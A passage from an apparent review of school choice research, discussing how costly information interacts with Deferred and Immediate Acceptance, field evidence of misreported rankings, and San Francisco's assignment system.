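We probably can't infer much about parents from the overpayment. A hundred points were worth one dollar, so under Deferred Acceptance the average student offered about four cents too much to learn her own value. Curiosity may easily lead a student to offer an extra four cents without leading a parent to spend a week visiting schools. Even at these prices, 15% of the students never offered anything. They did as well as the others when information was free, and generally worse when they had to buy it.

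Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that families respond to incentives without judging them accurately. In *Does Choice Increase Information?*, Lovenheim and Walsh analyzed more than 100 million searches on a school ratings website and found that families search more when local rules give them more choice. *Search and Biased Beliefs in Education Markets* (2024) reports that households in Chile's national system don't know all the schools, and that their mistaken beliefs lead them to misjudge the value of searching.

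The experiment also shows how one student's learning can help another. A student who comes first in the lottery and learns that B suits her gains 10 points by choosing it, and she leaves A for somebody else. Theory predicts that if all three students learned their own values under Deferred Acceptance, each would gain 5.24 points on average, about eight times what any one of them should pay for the information. When Chen and He gave everyone the information for free, the observed gain was 4.26 points. When students had to buy it, only 30% of them got it, and there was no significant gain under Deferred Acceptance.

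### How safe applications discourage learning

Lee (2026) argues in *Preference Learning in School Choice Problems* that strategy-proofness itself weakens students' reason to learn about schools. In his model, a large number of students apply to three schools. A lottery sets their priorities, and nobody knows the result in advance. The worst school is worth 0 to everyone and the average school 1. The superior school is worth *v* + *θ*, where *v* is the same for everybody and *θ* is a student's personal fit, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Students know *v* but must spend resources to learn about *θ*.

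Suppose *v* = 0.6 and each school has room for a third of the students. The superior school is then worth 1.1 on average, so a student who knows nothing about her fit should rank it first. But 40% of students have a fit below 0.4 and would be better off at the average school.

If learning is free, 60% of students rank the superior school first under Deferred Acceptance. The lottery picks among them, and the seats are worth 1.3 on average to those who get them. If nobody learns, all students rank it first, and its seats are worth 1.1 on average. Everyone ranks the worst school last and its seats still fill, so the whole loss comes from giving seats at the superior school to students who don't suit it.

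Now take a single student who is deciding whether to learn. Under Deferred Acceptance she ends up at the worst school with probability 1/3 whichever of the other two she ranks first, so her list matters only for which of those two she gets. If a share *r* of students rank the superior school first, each of them gets in with probability 1/(3*r*). Learning her fit helps her only if it is below 0.4, in which case it saves her from a school that is worth 0.2 less to her on average than the alternative. It also helps only if the superior school would have admitted her. The value of learning her fit exactly is therefore

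0.4 × 0.2 × 1/(3*r*).

This comes to 0.044 if everyone else knows their fit (*r* = 0.6), but only 0.027 if nobody else does (*r* = 1). So a student has less reason to learn their fit when others haven't learned theirs.

Lee uses this to trace what happens when a district switches from Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance. He measures information by how much it reduces a student's uncertainty about her fit, and lets students choose both what to learn and how much. Solving his equations for a cost of 0.1 per unit of information gives the following sequence.

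1. Under Immediate Acceptance, 52% of students rank the superior school first. The rest are put off by the risk of being rejected there and then finding the average school full.
2. The district switches. Ranking the superior school first no longer makes the worst school more likely, so even if students expect the same competition as before, 72% now rank it first.
3. The crowding lowers the chance of getting in from 64% to 46%. Learning pays less, students learn less, and more of them fall back on the school that looks best on average. The share rises to 79%.
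4. That lowers the chance of admission again, and the share rises to 81%. It settles at 82%, with a 41% chance of getting in.

About two thirds of the increase comes directly from removing the risk, and the feedback between crowding and learning adds the rest. The next table compares the results at three cost levels.

| Cost of information | Share ranking the superior school first, Deferred Acceptance | Average value of its seats | Share under Immediate Acceptance | Average value of its seats |
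| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 60% | 1.30 | 52% | 1.34 |
| 0.1 per unit | 82% | 1.15 | 52% | 1.28 |
| Too high for anyone to learn | 100% | 1.10 | 52% | 1.10 |

Deferred Acceptance does slightly worse even when information is free, because students who are nearly indifferent between the two schools still apply to the superior one and crowd out students who would benefit much more. Economists already knew this, but Lee shows that the gap widens as the cost of information rises, here from 0.04 to 0.13. But with these numbers, students stop learning altogether under Deferred Acceptance once the cost passes about 0.13 per unit, and at very high costs the two mechanisms do equally well.

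Lee's measure of efficiency also leaves out what students spend on learning about schools. At a learning cost of 0.1, his formula implies that they spend about three times as much under Immediate Acceptance as under Deferred Acceptance, which offsets roughly two fifths of Immediate Acceptance's efficiency advantage.

### When Deferred Acceptance does as well or better

Lee points out that Deferred Acceptance is not always the less efficient mechanism. His model has a single lottery, so no student has a safe school. If students instead have priority at their neighbourhood schools, a student under Immediate Acceptance might rank hers first out of fear of ending up somewhere worse, even if a school across town would suit her better. Deferred Acceptance lets her try the other school without giving up her priority at home. Many districts have neighbourhood priorities, so this is a serious limit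 on Lee's result.

Immediate Acceptance can also lose its advantage over Deferred Acceptance when students find it hard to learn how strongly they prefer one school to another. In one of Chen and He's numerical examples, three students compete for two schools with one seat each. Most students slightly prefer the first school, some strongly prefer it, and a few strongly prefer the second. If students know how strong their preferences are, Immediate Acceptance gives them an average utility of 0.6294, slightly more than the 0.6232 under Deferred Acceptance. If they know only their rankings, Immediate Acceptance falls to 0.6224, slightly below Deferred Acceptance, which stays the same. Students who strongly prefer the first school can't tell that they do, so they apply to the second too often and sometimes take it from a student who strongly prefers it.

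In another of their examples, the advantage of Immediate Acceptance shrinks to nothing as learning gets harder. Immediate Acceptance gives 0.54 and Deferred Acceptance 0.50 when learning takes no effort, and both give 0.44 when nobody can learn anything. The case for Immediate Acceptance therefore seems strongest when learning takes enough effort to discourage students under Deferred Acceptance but not under Immediate Acceptance. It also requires families to understand the rules, and in Boston many apparently did not.

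### Why too few families learn

The economist Georgy Artemov asks in *Assignment mechanisms* how much learning would be best for applicants as a whole. One of his examples has five applicants, one seat each at schools A and B, and three seats at school C. School A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. School B is worth 1.5 or −1 with equal probability, so an uninformed applicant ranks the schools A, B, C. The applicants choose in a random order.

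If nobody learns, each applicant has a 1/5 chance of A and a 1/5 chance of B. If one applicant learns she prefers B to A, the other four face less competition for A. Their chance of getting it rises to 1/4, and their chance of B falls to 3/20. They are just as likely as before to avoid C, but more likely to get the school they prefer. The informed applicant gets nothing in return for helping them, so she may decide not to learn even when the group's gain would outweigh her effort.

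Learning can also hurt other applicants once many of them are informed. Suppose three applicants have learned about the schools. The first prefers B to A, and the other two dislike B. If a fourth applicant learns that he prefers B, the first applicant's chance of getting B falls from 16/30 to 13/30. She gains a small chance of getting A, but it doesn't make up for the loss. The seat the fourth applicant gives up at A may go to someone who would otherwise have gone to C, which doesn't reduce the competition for B.

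In the settings Artemov analyses, the benefit to others is the larger effect as long as learning is fairly unlikely to change an applicant's mind. Among the schools that would admit her, she may turn out to prefer one other than the school with the highest public ranking. If the probability of this is below about 1/3, too few applicants learn. His proofs cover fairly specific cases, but he found few exceptions in simulations of a richer model. He also assumes that uninformed applicants all follow the same public ranking. If they chose the nearest school instead, their lists would already differ and the result would not apply.

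He considers three remedies, each of which can help some applicants without harming any. A district could tell applicants their priorities before they decide whether to learn about schools, or use taxes to subsidise learning, for example through information sessions in poorer neighbourhoods. It could also reserve some seats for applicants who make the effort to learn. New York has given priority to students who attended open days, though such a rule favours parents who can get time off work.

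All this assumes private values. *School choice with costly information acquisition* (Maxey, 2024) finds that when students share the same tastes, high-priority students who search leave worse seats for the rest, which causes the curse of acceptance.

### Learning about schools that are out of reach

Families may also spend weeks comparing schools their child could never have gotten into, because under Deferred Acceptance students submit a complete list before they know which schools would take them.

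Hakimov, Kübler and Pan (2023), in *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets*, studied this problem when all universities rank students the same way, for instance by exam score. Deferred Acceptance then gives the same result as *serial dictatorship*, in which students choose in order of priority from the remaining places. The researchers compared a direct version, where every student submits a list in advance, with a sequential version, where each student sees which places are left before choosing and can wait until then to learn about them. They prove that every student does at least as well in the sequential version as in the direct one.

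In their laboratory experiment, students in the sequential version got better places and spent less on information. They made fewer mistakes about what to investigate, since they did not have to guess which universities would be available. A third version kept the direct procedure but published cutoff scores from earlier years. Students also did better in this version than in the plain direct one, but only when information was expensive, and because they spent less rather than because they got better places. In a follow-up with intermediate costs and a different way of learning, publishing cutoffs did not significantly improve results.

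The sequential version would be slow in a large system, and Hakimov and colleagues know of no country that uses exactly this procedure for admissions. Tunisia uses a similar procedure, which divides applicants into three groups by priority and publishes the remaining places before the next group submits its lists. Past cutoffs are quicker to use but less reliable. In Ghana, the correlation between schools' cutoffs in 2007 and 2008 was 0.84 overall but as low as 0.37 for less selective schools.

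A theoretical result by Sophie Bade (2015) also favours serial dictatorship. As Hakimov and colleagues summarise it, when students must pay to learn their own preferences, serial dictatorship is the only strategy-proof and *non-bossy* mechanism that cannot be improved on for some students, in expectation, without hurting others. Non-bossy means that no student can change what others get without changing what she gets. Deferred Acceptance generally fails this condition, as Ben showed when he ranked C first and changed Ana's and Cal's schools but not his own. Bade's theorem therefore bears more on top trading cycles than on Deferred Acceptance. However, Chen and He report Harless and Manjunath's finding that top trading cycles does better than serial dictatorship on welfare measures that favour the worse off. In Harless and Manjunath's model, students choose which one school to learn about,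 at no cost, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Letting students wait may not work when priorities differ from school to school. In *Information Acquisition in Matching Markets*, Immorlica, Leshno and colleagues (2020) study stable outcomes in which every student has learned exactly what she would have chosen to learn if she had known her menu from the start. They prove that such outcomes exist under fairly general conditions, but that no procedure can guarantee finding one without outside information about demand, even if students learn whatever they are told to learn.

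They call the obstacle an *information deadlock*. Suppose there are three equal groups of students, X, Y and Z, and three colleges, each with room for two groups.

| Group | Sure of a place at | Gets into the remaining college only if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 and 3 | Y and Z leave room at 1 |
| Y | 1 and 3 | X and Z leave room at 2 |
| Z | 1 and 2 | X and Y leave room at 3 |

A student in X would like to visit college 1 first if it is open to her, and college 2 first if it isn't. Whether college 1 is open depends on what students in Y and Z decide after they have visited colleges. They are waiting too, because their menus depend on what students in X decide, so somebody has to go first and risk visiting the wrong college.

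A district can break the deadlock with outside information, either by publishing past cutoffs or by asking a sample of students to investigate more than they need to and then estimating demand from their answers. Universities in Australia announce cutoffs in advance and stick to them, adjusting the number of places if too many students qualify. A school with a fixed number of classrooms has less freedom to adjust its places.

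### Who loses most

Students with low priority have less reason to learn about schools. Bucher and Caplin (2021), in *Inattention and Inequity in School Matching*, show this with three students and three one-seat schools. The schools all rank the students in the same order, and the students know it. Each school is either good or bad for a given student, and she can find out more with effort.

The top student always gets the school she ranks first, so she benefits fully from whatever she learns about her favourite. The second student gets her first choice with probability 2/3 and her second choice otherwise, so she has to spread her effort over more schools and benefits less from it. The third student gets whichever school is left, however she ranks the schools, so she doesn't learn about any of them.

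Suppose that one unit of information costs each of the three students as much as a good school is worth. If it is equally likely that exactly one school is good and that exactly two are, the top student gets 42% of what she would gain from full and free information, and the second student gets 22% of what she would gain, which is a smaller amount to begin with. Subtracting the cost of learning lowers these shares to 22% and 11%. The second student's cost of learning would have to fall by more than half for her to catch up.

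In the model, the second student chooses differently only because of her place in the queue, but an outside observer might conclude that she finds it harder to get information or cares less about school. If low-priority students also come from families with less time and fewer contacts, the two disadvantages add up. Bucher and Caplin give an example in which Immediate Acceptance reduces the inequality by giving students more equal incentives to learn.

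Their result applies most clearly to admissions by exam score, where students know roughly where they stand before they start looking at schools. If admission depends only on a lottery drawn after families apply, all students have the same chances when they choose what to learn, so this source of inequality disappears. Families still differ in how easily they can learn about schools.

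## Do families misreport or give up in practice, and is missing information the cause?

A sizeable minority of applicants misreport under Deferred Acceptance, even after repeated advice not to. In the field studies that can detect this, between a fifth and a third of the lists where a misreport could show up contain one. Most of these misreports don't harm the applicant. Ignorance about schools can't be the cause, because the studies look at how applicants rank two versions of the same programme. Ignorance probably makes many sincere lists inaccurate, but that is much harder to observe and the evidence is weaker.

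Nearly all the data come from university applicants and medical students, who have more education than the average parent filling in a school form. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (2023), a review of this research, treats such mistakes as clearly established but concedes that most of the field doesn't yet consider them central to its work.

### How researchers detect a misreport

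If a family lists the hill school above the river school, an outsider usually can't tell whether it prefers the hill school. In the laboratory, researchers pay a known sum for each option, so anyone who ranks a smaller sum above a larger one has misreported. Outside the laboratory, they can ask applicants whether their lists were honest, or look for two options that almost everyone would rank the same way.

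Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found such a pair in Israeli graduate admissions in psychology, which switched to a version of Deferred Acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarship was prestigious and came with no obligations, and the programmes never saw the lists. Yet 137 (19.5%) of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in such a programme ranked it above the funded place or left the funded place out.

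Carelessness is an unlikely explanation because the website warned anyone who ranked only one version. A few applicants might dislike scholarships for private reasons, but 24 of the 289 lists with several such programmes put the scholarship version first at one programme and not at another.

The 19.5% covers only lists in which this kind of misreport could appear, and the share of all lists is about 7%. Applicants can also misreport in undetectable ways. In a telephone survey of 292 applicants in 2015, 59 said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they truly preferred, and only 18 of these were among the 53 respondents with a detectable misreport. So 94 of the 292, about a third, showed at least one sign of misreporting. Asking people is not very reliable either, since only 29 of the 53 admitted their misreport.

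In Hungary, about 100,000 people a year apply to university through another version of Deferred Acceptance. They can list each programme with and without a tuition waiver, and the application fee depends on the number of programmes, so adding the waiver version is free. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, examined 525,275 lists from 2009 to 2014 and found that applicants passed up a waiver in 11.1% of them, usually by leaving the waiver version out. Among lists that included any unfunded place, the share was 27.1%.

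Ranking the waiver version below the unfunded one has much the same effect as leaving it out, because an applicant who qualifies for the waiver almost always qualifies for the unfunded place too, and gets whichever she listed first. Exceptions are rare enough that one made a headline on a Hungarian news site in 2017, when the cutoff for unfunded medicine was higher than the cutoff for medicine with the waiver.

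Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools about the American residency match, which places medical graduates in hospital training posts. The students had submitted their lists but did not yet know the results. Of these students, 17% said their list differed from their true preferences, but only 5% said they had chosen it strategically. Another 11% gave some other reason, often family or location, and many of them may have been sincere. For example, a student might like one hospital best but rank another first because her husband works nearby. All things considered, she does prefer the hospital she ranked first.

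Rees-Jones also asked students how happy and satisfied they expected to be at each of their top four hospitals. These predictions matched the rankings less closely among students who said they had misreported, so what they said about misreporting seems at least partly accurate. The 5% are fairly good evidence of strategic reports, but the 11% could have almost any explanation.

### Misunderstanding the rules

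Some people misreport even when they know exactly what each option is worth. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 medical students who had just submitted their real lists for the 2017 match. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals, each worth an Amazon gift card of a stated value, under the same procedure as the real match. Every student had some chance at every hospital, so ranking the hospitals out of order of value lowered a student's expected earnings.

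Of these students, 23.3% submitted such a list. The experimenters gave each student a random test score, which affected how the hospitals ranked her. Students' chances affected whether they misreported, although they shouldn't have. The misreporting rate was 28.6% in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0% in the second-highest.

Hassidim and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an experiment by Shengwu Li. Groups of four people ranked four cash prizes, and a computer assigned the prizes in order of a random priority score. In 29% of the lists, the prizes were not in order of value, and misreporting was more than 30 percentage points more common at the lowest priority than at the highest. Li's participants had not heard that honest ranking was best, so the overall rate may be higher than in a well-run district. But both experiments show that poor prospects in themselves lead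 people to misreport.

Li has also suggested why some strategy-proof mechanisms are hard to understand. He calls a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, roughly, the worst that can happen after an honest choice is at least as good as the best that can happen after a dishonest one. Deferred Acceptance fails this test because an honest list can get a student her third choice if competition is fierce, while a false list can get her second choice if it isn't. To see that honesty is still safe, she has to hold the other students' lists fixed and compare her own possible lists case by case. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski later proved that no stable mechanism can in general be obviously strategy-proof, so a district that wants stability has to rely on explaining to families why honesty is safe.

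Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested several explanations of Deferred Acceptance in the laboratory. Many participants learned to work out its results correctly but still did not grasp that honest ranking was safe. Participants understood this significantly better from a description in terms of the menu than from the other explanations. That description had only a small average effect on how people ranked, but participants whose understanding passed a certain threshold ranked honestly at very high rates.

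This suggests but doesn't prove that misunderstanding accounts for much of the misreporting in the laboratory, because the experimenters could vary the description but not people's understanding directly, and people who do well on a comprehension test may just be more careful. According to *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2024) also tested whether descriptions that make strategy-proofness more apparent improve honest reporting.

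Plain advice may work better than explanation. Rees-Jones describes an experiment with top trading cycles in which Guillen and Hakimov found that advising participants to be honest increased truthful reporting substantially more than explaining the mechanism in detail did. But the Israeli applicants received such advice in every email and letter from the matching system, and the organisers answered dozens of emails about it. In a survey after the 2014 match, 18% of respondents still saw a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, although the question included a reminder that there was none. Most of them couldn't explain why they thought so.

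These applicants had been told the rules but either hadn't absorbed them or didn't believe them. When Israeli applicants explained why they had ranked an unfunded place above a funded one, the most common reasons were that their chances of a scholarship were slim and that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. Those who wanted to improve their odds were reporting strategically, even though the strategy can't work, but those who cited slim chances may not have been.

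### Schools that seem out of reach

Other lists can do just as well as an honest one. Ana could have left school A off her list and still got B, because A was never on her menu. Fack, Grenet and He (2015), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible". Students are most tempted to do it where admission depends on grades or exam scores, because they then have a good idea which schools would reject them.

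Fack and colleagues looked for misreporting among 1,590 students applying to 11 academic high schools in southern Paris, which ranked applicants by grades and gave priority to those from low-income families. They compared two assumptions about the students' lists. One was that students had listed their favourite schools honestly. The other was only that each student ended up at her favourite among the schools that would have admitted her. The data fitted the second assumption better, and some students seemed to have left out the most selective schools because their chances were low. However, the tests depend on a particular statistical model of students' preferences, and Paris capped lists at eight schools, which gave students another reason to leave out schools that were unlikely to admit them.

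In Victoria, Australia, many university courses came in two versions, identical except that one cost about 60% less. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied applicants in 2007 who listed fewer than the 12 courses allowed, and so could have added the cheaper version. Of the 2,915 who listed a full-price course that also came at the reduced price, 1,009 left out the reduced-price version of at least one such course. Adding it would have changed the result for between 14 and 201 of them, depending on where they would have ranked it. Hassidim and colleagues and Shorrer and Sóvágó made the same kind of calculation, with the following results.

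| | Lists where a misreport could show | Share with a misreport | Share of those applicants who lost money by it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, 2014–15 | 704 | 19.5% | 2–8% |
| Hungary, 2009–14 | about 214,000 | 27.1% | 12–19% |
| Victoria, 2007 | 2,915 | 35% | 1–20% |

The low end of each range applies if the applicant would have ranked the cheaper version just above the expensive one, and the high end applies if she would have ranked it first or nearly first.

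Victorian applicants could revise their lists, including after they learned their exam scores. Over time, more of them left out the cheaper version of a course, but fewer were worse off as a result. This would be expected if applicants ignored places they had no hope of getting and took more care over the rest. Artemov and colleagues found that weaker students left out more courses even among applicants with the same exam score, so misunderstanding still seems to play some part.

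The best evidence that poor chances cause misreporting outside the laboratory comes from Hungary, where the government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in three fields in late 2011. In business and economics, for example, the number fell from 4,900 to 250. Applicants in their last year of school passed up a waiver in 5.5% of applications in the affected fields before the cut and in 24.7% in 2013, while the share in other fields hardly changed.

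The government began to require students with waivers to work in Hungary after graduating or repay the money. That could have put some people off, but it applied in every field and so can't explain the difference. Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared programmes on the same applicant's list before the reform, and found that applicants were more likely to pass up a waiver where waivers were harder to get. A general failure to understand the rules, or ignorance about the programmes, seems unlikely to produce either result by itself.

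An applicant who leaves out a hopeless option is not reporting strategically in the sense used here, because she isn't trying to change the outcome. What she does list may be sincere and accurate, but she may misjudge her chances. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, put the average loss in Hungary at $6,600 among those who lost a waiver. The timetable there probably makes such errors more likely. Applicants submit their lists in February, before their final grades and exams, and in July they can reorder or delete entries but not add any. A student who does better than she expected can't ask for the waiver she left out.

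The missing information that matters here is therefore about admission chances. A family needs it only if it leaves schools it likes off its list, which it could do without risk if it knew its chances exactly.

Lotteries make it riskier to leave a school off the list, since a good lottery number can get a student into almost any school, but some omissions are still harmless. *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* (Che, Hahm and He, 2024) gives an example with three schools that use the same lottery number. School A always has the highest cutoff, then B, then C. A student who prefers B to A and A to C can leave out A without changing her assignment, because any number that would get her into A would also get her into B. She still has to rank B above C.

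Leaving a school off a list may not hurt the student, but it can mislead a district that treats the lists as a record of what families want. Che and colleagues studied high school choice on Staten Island and simulated reforms that would end priorities based on grades and address. Assuming that students don't want the schools they leave out cuts the predicted effect on the racial gap in school composition to about half of what it is when the model allows for students omitting schools that seem unattainable. Even the larger effect was modest, partly because housing on the island is segregated.

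### Fees and effort

If adding a school to the list takes money or effort, a family may reasonably leave out one it probably won't get. Fack and colleagues show that even a tiny amount of either can be reason enough, since the expected benefit of listing a school the family is very unlikely to get is also tiny. This can explain why lists are short, but not why 73 of 652 Israeli lists (11.2%) included both versions of a programme and put the worse one first.

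Missing information doesn't explain the Hungarian omissions very well either. Some applicants may have wrongly believed that the waiver version cost extra. To check, Shorrer and Sóvágó looked at applicants who had listed four or more places in three or fewer programmes, and who must have noticed that they paid only the basic fee. Of these applicants, 7.9% still passed up a waiver.

Reversed pairs need another explanation, most likely the mistaken belief that asking for less improves one's chances. Another possibility is that people dislike being turned down by their first choice. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that an applicant who cares about this may put the place she expects to get at the top of her list, and that Deferred Acceptance isn't strategy-proof for her. She would be giving up a chance of a better place because of a real preference for avoiding disappointment, which isn't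 a preference about schools.

### Not knowing the schools

How applicants rank funded and unfunded places in the same programme doesn't show whether they know which programme would suit them. A student who had only just heard of a university could still rank its scholarship place above its unfunded one. To find lists that are sincere but inaccurate, researchers need to see whether people change their minds when they learn more.

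*Priority Transparency* summarises a 2018 study by Yusuke Narita, who found that a substantial share of New York City students revised their choices after the first match. The new choices depended more than the first ones had on things specific to the student, such as distance, language and who else attended the school. This suggests that many first lists were sincere but inaccurate, since misunderstanding the rules or disliking long forms would not obviously produce that pattern.

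The finding doesn't show how common inaccurate lists are. Families who revise are probably the ones who were unhappy with their first list or its result, and their circumstances may have changed. Families also know where they live before they first apply, so if distance counts for more the second time, they may have thought harder about the journey without learning anything new about the school. Their first list would still have been inaccurate, but a school directory wouldn't have corrected it.

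*Priority Transparency* also reports a finding by Grenet and colleagues (2022) that university applicants were more likely to rank a programme highly if its offer had reached them earlier. The date of an offer is not evidence of the programme's quality. Students probably look more closely at programmes they know they can attend, and come to like some of them better as a result. They may also just grow attached to the first offer. Either way, these students did not start out with the fixed and complete ranking that the theory assumes.

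### Short lists and families who don't take part

Chile's school system charges nothing for applications and sets no limit on the length of a list, yet about 60% of parents applying to high schools rank three schools or fewer. Nath (2020), in *Preference Estimation in Deferred Acceptance with Partial School Rankings*, explains this with a simple rule. Write *u* for what a school is worth to the family and *u*₀ for what the child will get if no listed school admits her. If *c* is the effort of adding a school and *p* is the chance of getting in, the family lists the school only if

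*u* − *c*/*p* > *u*₀.

Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if the expected gain is at least 1 unit. A school with a 50% chance of admission is then worth listing only if it is at least 2 units better than the default, and a school with a 5% chance only if it is at least 20 units better.

A list of two schools could therefore come from a family with a good default, a family that finds the process exhausting, or a family that thinks it has no chance elsewhere. Ignorance can affect any of these terms, since finding out about an unfamiliar school is part of *c*, and the family may also misjudge *p* or *u*. A researcher can't identify the cause from the length of the list alone. Even if a student listed two schools because her chances were poor, the researcher can't assume she knew about the rest, since students with poor chances also have less reason to learn about schools.

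Two families who submit the same short list can face very different risks, because the default varies a lot between families. A Chilean child who is admitted to none of her listed schools keeps her place at her current school if it continues into the next stage. Otherwise, the system sends her to the nearest public school with room, and schools with empty seats tend to have low test scores.

Nath finds that whether a family lists the highest-scoring schools nearby depends most on the child's earlier test scores. High-scoring children from poor homes apply to these schools too, although richer families may find it easier to manage a long journey. Fear of rejection probably doesn't fully explain why weaker students don't apply, because Chile fills most places by lottery within broad priority groups. Their parents may think a demanding school would be a bad match, and the lists don't show whether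 they are right.

In Hungary, richer applicants were more likely to pass up a tuition waiver, perhaps because they needed it less. Weaker students were also more likely to do so. The waivers that these applicants lost by mistake went, on average, to poorer applicants, many of whom had listed only places with a waiver and might not have gone to university without one. A poor applicant who lists only places with a waiver has also submitted a short list, but it may accurately reflect what she can afford.

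Families who miss the deadline submit no list, so studies of submitted lists leave them out. Some families presumably don't take part because they are happy with their current school. In Chile, for example, students who already attend high-scoring schools are less likely to enter the match. But when a child is finishing the last grade their school offers, not taking part leaves the choice of the next school to the default.

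## What happened in San Francisco?

For more than a decade, families in San Francisco could rank as many of the city's public elementary schools as they liked. In October 2026 the school board voted to replace this system with a guaranteed seat near home. Researchers who interviewed parents blamed the old system's problems partly on the assumption that families already know what they want. Parents struggled to learn about schools, but segregation, distance and the unpredictability of the lottery seem to explain more of what happened.

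### The rules

The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) introduced the system in 2011, mainly to reduce racial isolation and stop underserved students from being concentrated in the same schools. Siblings of current students had the highest priority. Children from the 20% of census tracts with the lowest test scores came second, a priority the district calls CTIP1, and children from the school's own attendance area came third. A separate lottery for each programme broke ties. The district assigned children who got none of the schools they listed to the nearest school with room.

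The district began with a variant of top trading cycles. In the standard version, each student points to her favourite school that still has a seat, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. When a loop forms, every student in it gets the school she points to and leaves, and the others point again. The standard version is strategy-proof because loops that form before a student leaves don't involve her, and any trade open to her stays open until she takes one.

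Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, who advised the district, report in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (2022) that San Francisco's variant was not strategy-proof. It chose trades to improve the outcome for as many students as possible. The district's description was vague, so the exact rule is unclear, but a simple rule with that aim can reward a student for misreporting their preferences. Suppose there are four schools with one seat each.

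| Student | Top priority at | True ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jo | J | K, L, J |
| Kit | K | J, K |
| Lou | L | M, L |
| Mo | M | J, M |

Under standard top trading cycles, Jo and Kit swap and both get their first choice, while Lou and Mo stay where they have priority. A rule that maximizes the number of students who improve would instead send Jo to L, Lou to M and Mo to J, because that helps three students instead of two. Jo then gets only her second choice. If she leaves L off her list, the three-way trade is no longer possible, and she gets K.

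Allman and colleagues, who recommended Deferred Acceptance, date the switch to 2019. Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023) date it to 2014 in *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, although the two papers share two authors. The later date is more credible because Allman and colleagues only started working with the district in 2018.

### What parents found hard

For *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, read 12 Reddit threads about the system, and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The parents described researching schools as a heavy burden. The city's 72 elementary schools offer about 150 programmes, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. Information online was scattered and inconsistent.

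None of the parents felt they clearly understood how the district assigned places. Many thought the process was mostly or entirely random because everyone calls it "the lottery", but the lottery only breaks ties between children with the same priority. Still, "lottery" was a fair description for a family with no special priority at a popular school across town, since most of its rivals would be either tied with it or ahead of it.

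Parents also gave one another conflicting advice. One parent had heard that a family should list as many schools as possible, and also that listing only two would improve its chances of getting them. Listing only two doesn't help under Deferred Acceptance, but it may sometimes have helped under the earlier procedure, as it did for Jo. Robertson and colleagues describe the system as strategy-proof and treat parents' strategies as contrary to its incentives, but the parents who applied in 2017 weren't necessarily mistaken.

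The interviews mostly reflect the experience of educated parents. Robertson and colleagues recruited through online parenting groups. All 12 interviewees who completed a survey came from households where at least one parent had a degree, and only one reported a low income. The researchers acknowledge hearing from too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families. If parents with these advantages found the process exhausting, others probably found it harder, but the interviews can't show how much harder.

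### Long lists and short lists

The application data cover a much wider group of families.

| | CTIP1 families | Other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Share assigned their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Third graders meeting the English standard, at the average child's school | 45.0% | 57.2% |

White applicants listed 16.5 schools on average. Robertson and colleagues take the longer lists as a sign that strategic behaviour may be more common among privileged families.

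List length is poor evidence of strategy, because a long list can be truthful. A family with a car and time for tours could easily find 16 schools that it prefers to its default. The long lists may well show an advantage in information and mobility.

Families may also submit short lists because they are almost certain to be admitted, as Robertson and colleagues point out. If 96% of CTIP1 families get their first choice, their lower choices affect only one family in 25.

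Near-certain admission doesn't fully explain the short lists. In the 2018–19 applications, Allman and colleagues found that white students listed an average of 15.9 programmes, Asian students 7.3, Latino students 6.1 and African American students 3.4. The medians were 10, 4, 3 and 2. Similar gaps remained after they accounted for CTIP1 eligibility. They suggest that families differ in information, time and understanding of the process, but describe their evidence for this as anecdotal. Families without a car may also have fewer schools they can use.

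It is also unclear how carefully families thought about the lower entries on a long list. Awadelkarim and colleagues could predict a family's later choices much better when their model accounted for the schools the family had already listed. This might mean that families apply different standards, or less care, as they go down the list, or that a family whose first choice is a Spanish programme tends to want another as its second.

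### Why priority did not lead to higher-scoring schools

CTIP1 children enrolled in schools with lower test scores even though they could get into almost any school they ranked first. So rejection can't explain much of the gap. Most of these families hadn't ranked a higher-scoring school first.

Some may not have known about those schools, but distance is at least as plausible a reason. Allman and colleagues estimated how families choose, using lists from 2014 to 2018. In their model, a programme's appeal to a family without CTIP1 priority falls by 2.8 times the square root of its distance in miles. Moving a programme from one mile away to four therefore lowers its appeal by 2.8, and makes the family

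*e*^2.8 ≈ 16

times less likely to rank it first relative to an unchanged alternative. For CTIP1 families the coefficient is 3.0, which gives a factor of about 20. Allman and colleagues conclude that CTIP1 families are more sensitive to distance, but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Both groups care a great deal about distance, and CTIP1 families live near the schools with low scores.

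The model can't separate the effect of the journey from the effect of familiarity, since parents usually know more about nearby schools. But for some families the journey was clearly the obstacle. One parent with no car told Robertson and colleagues that a suggested school three blocks uphill was out of reach with a kindergartner who had special needs. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council has also raised concerns about racism in racially diverse classrooms. A parent who avoids a high-scoring school for that reason may be well informed, and her list may be accurate.

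### Whether rankings can express what families need

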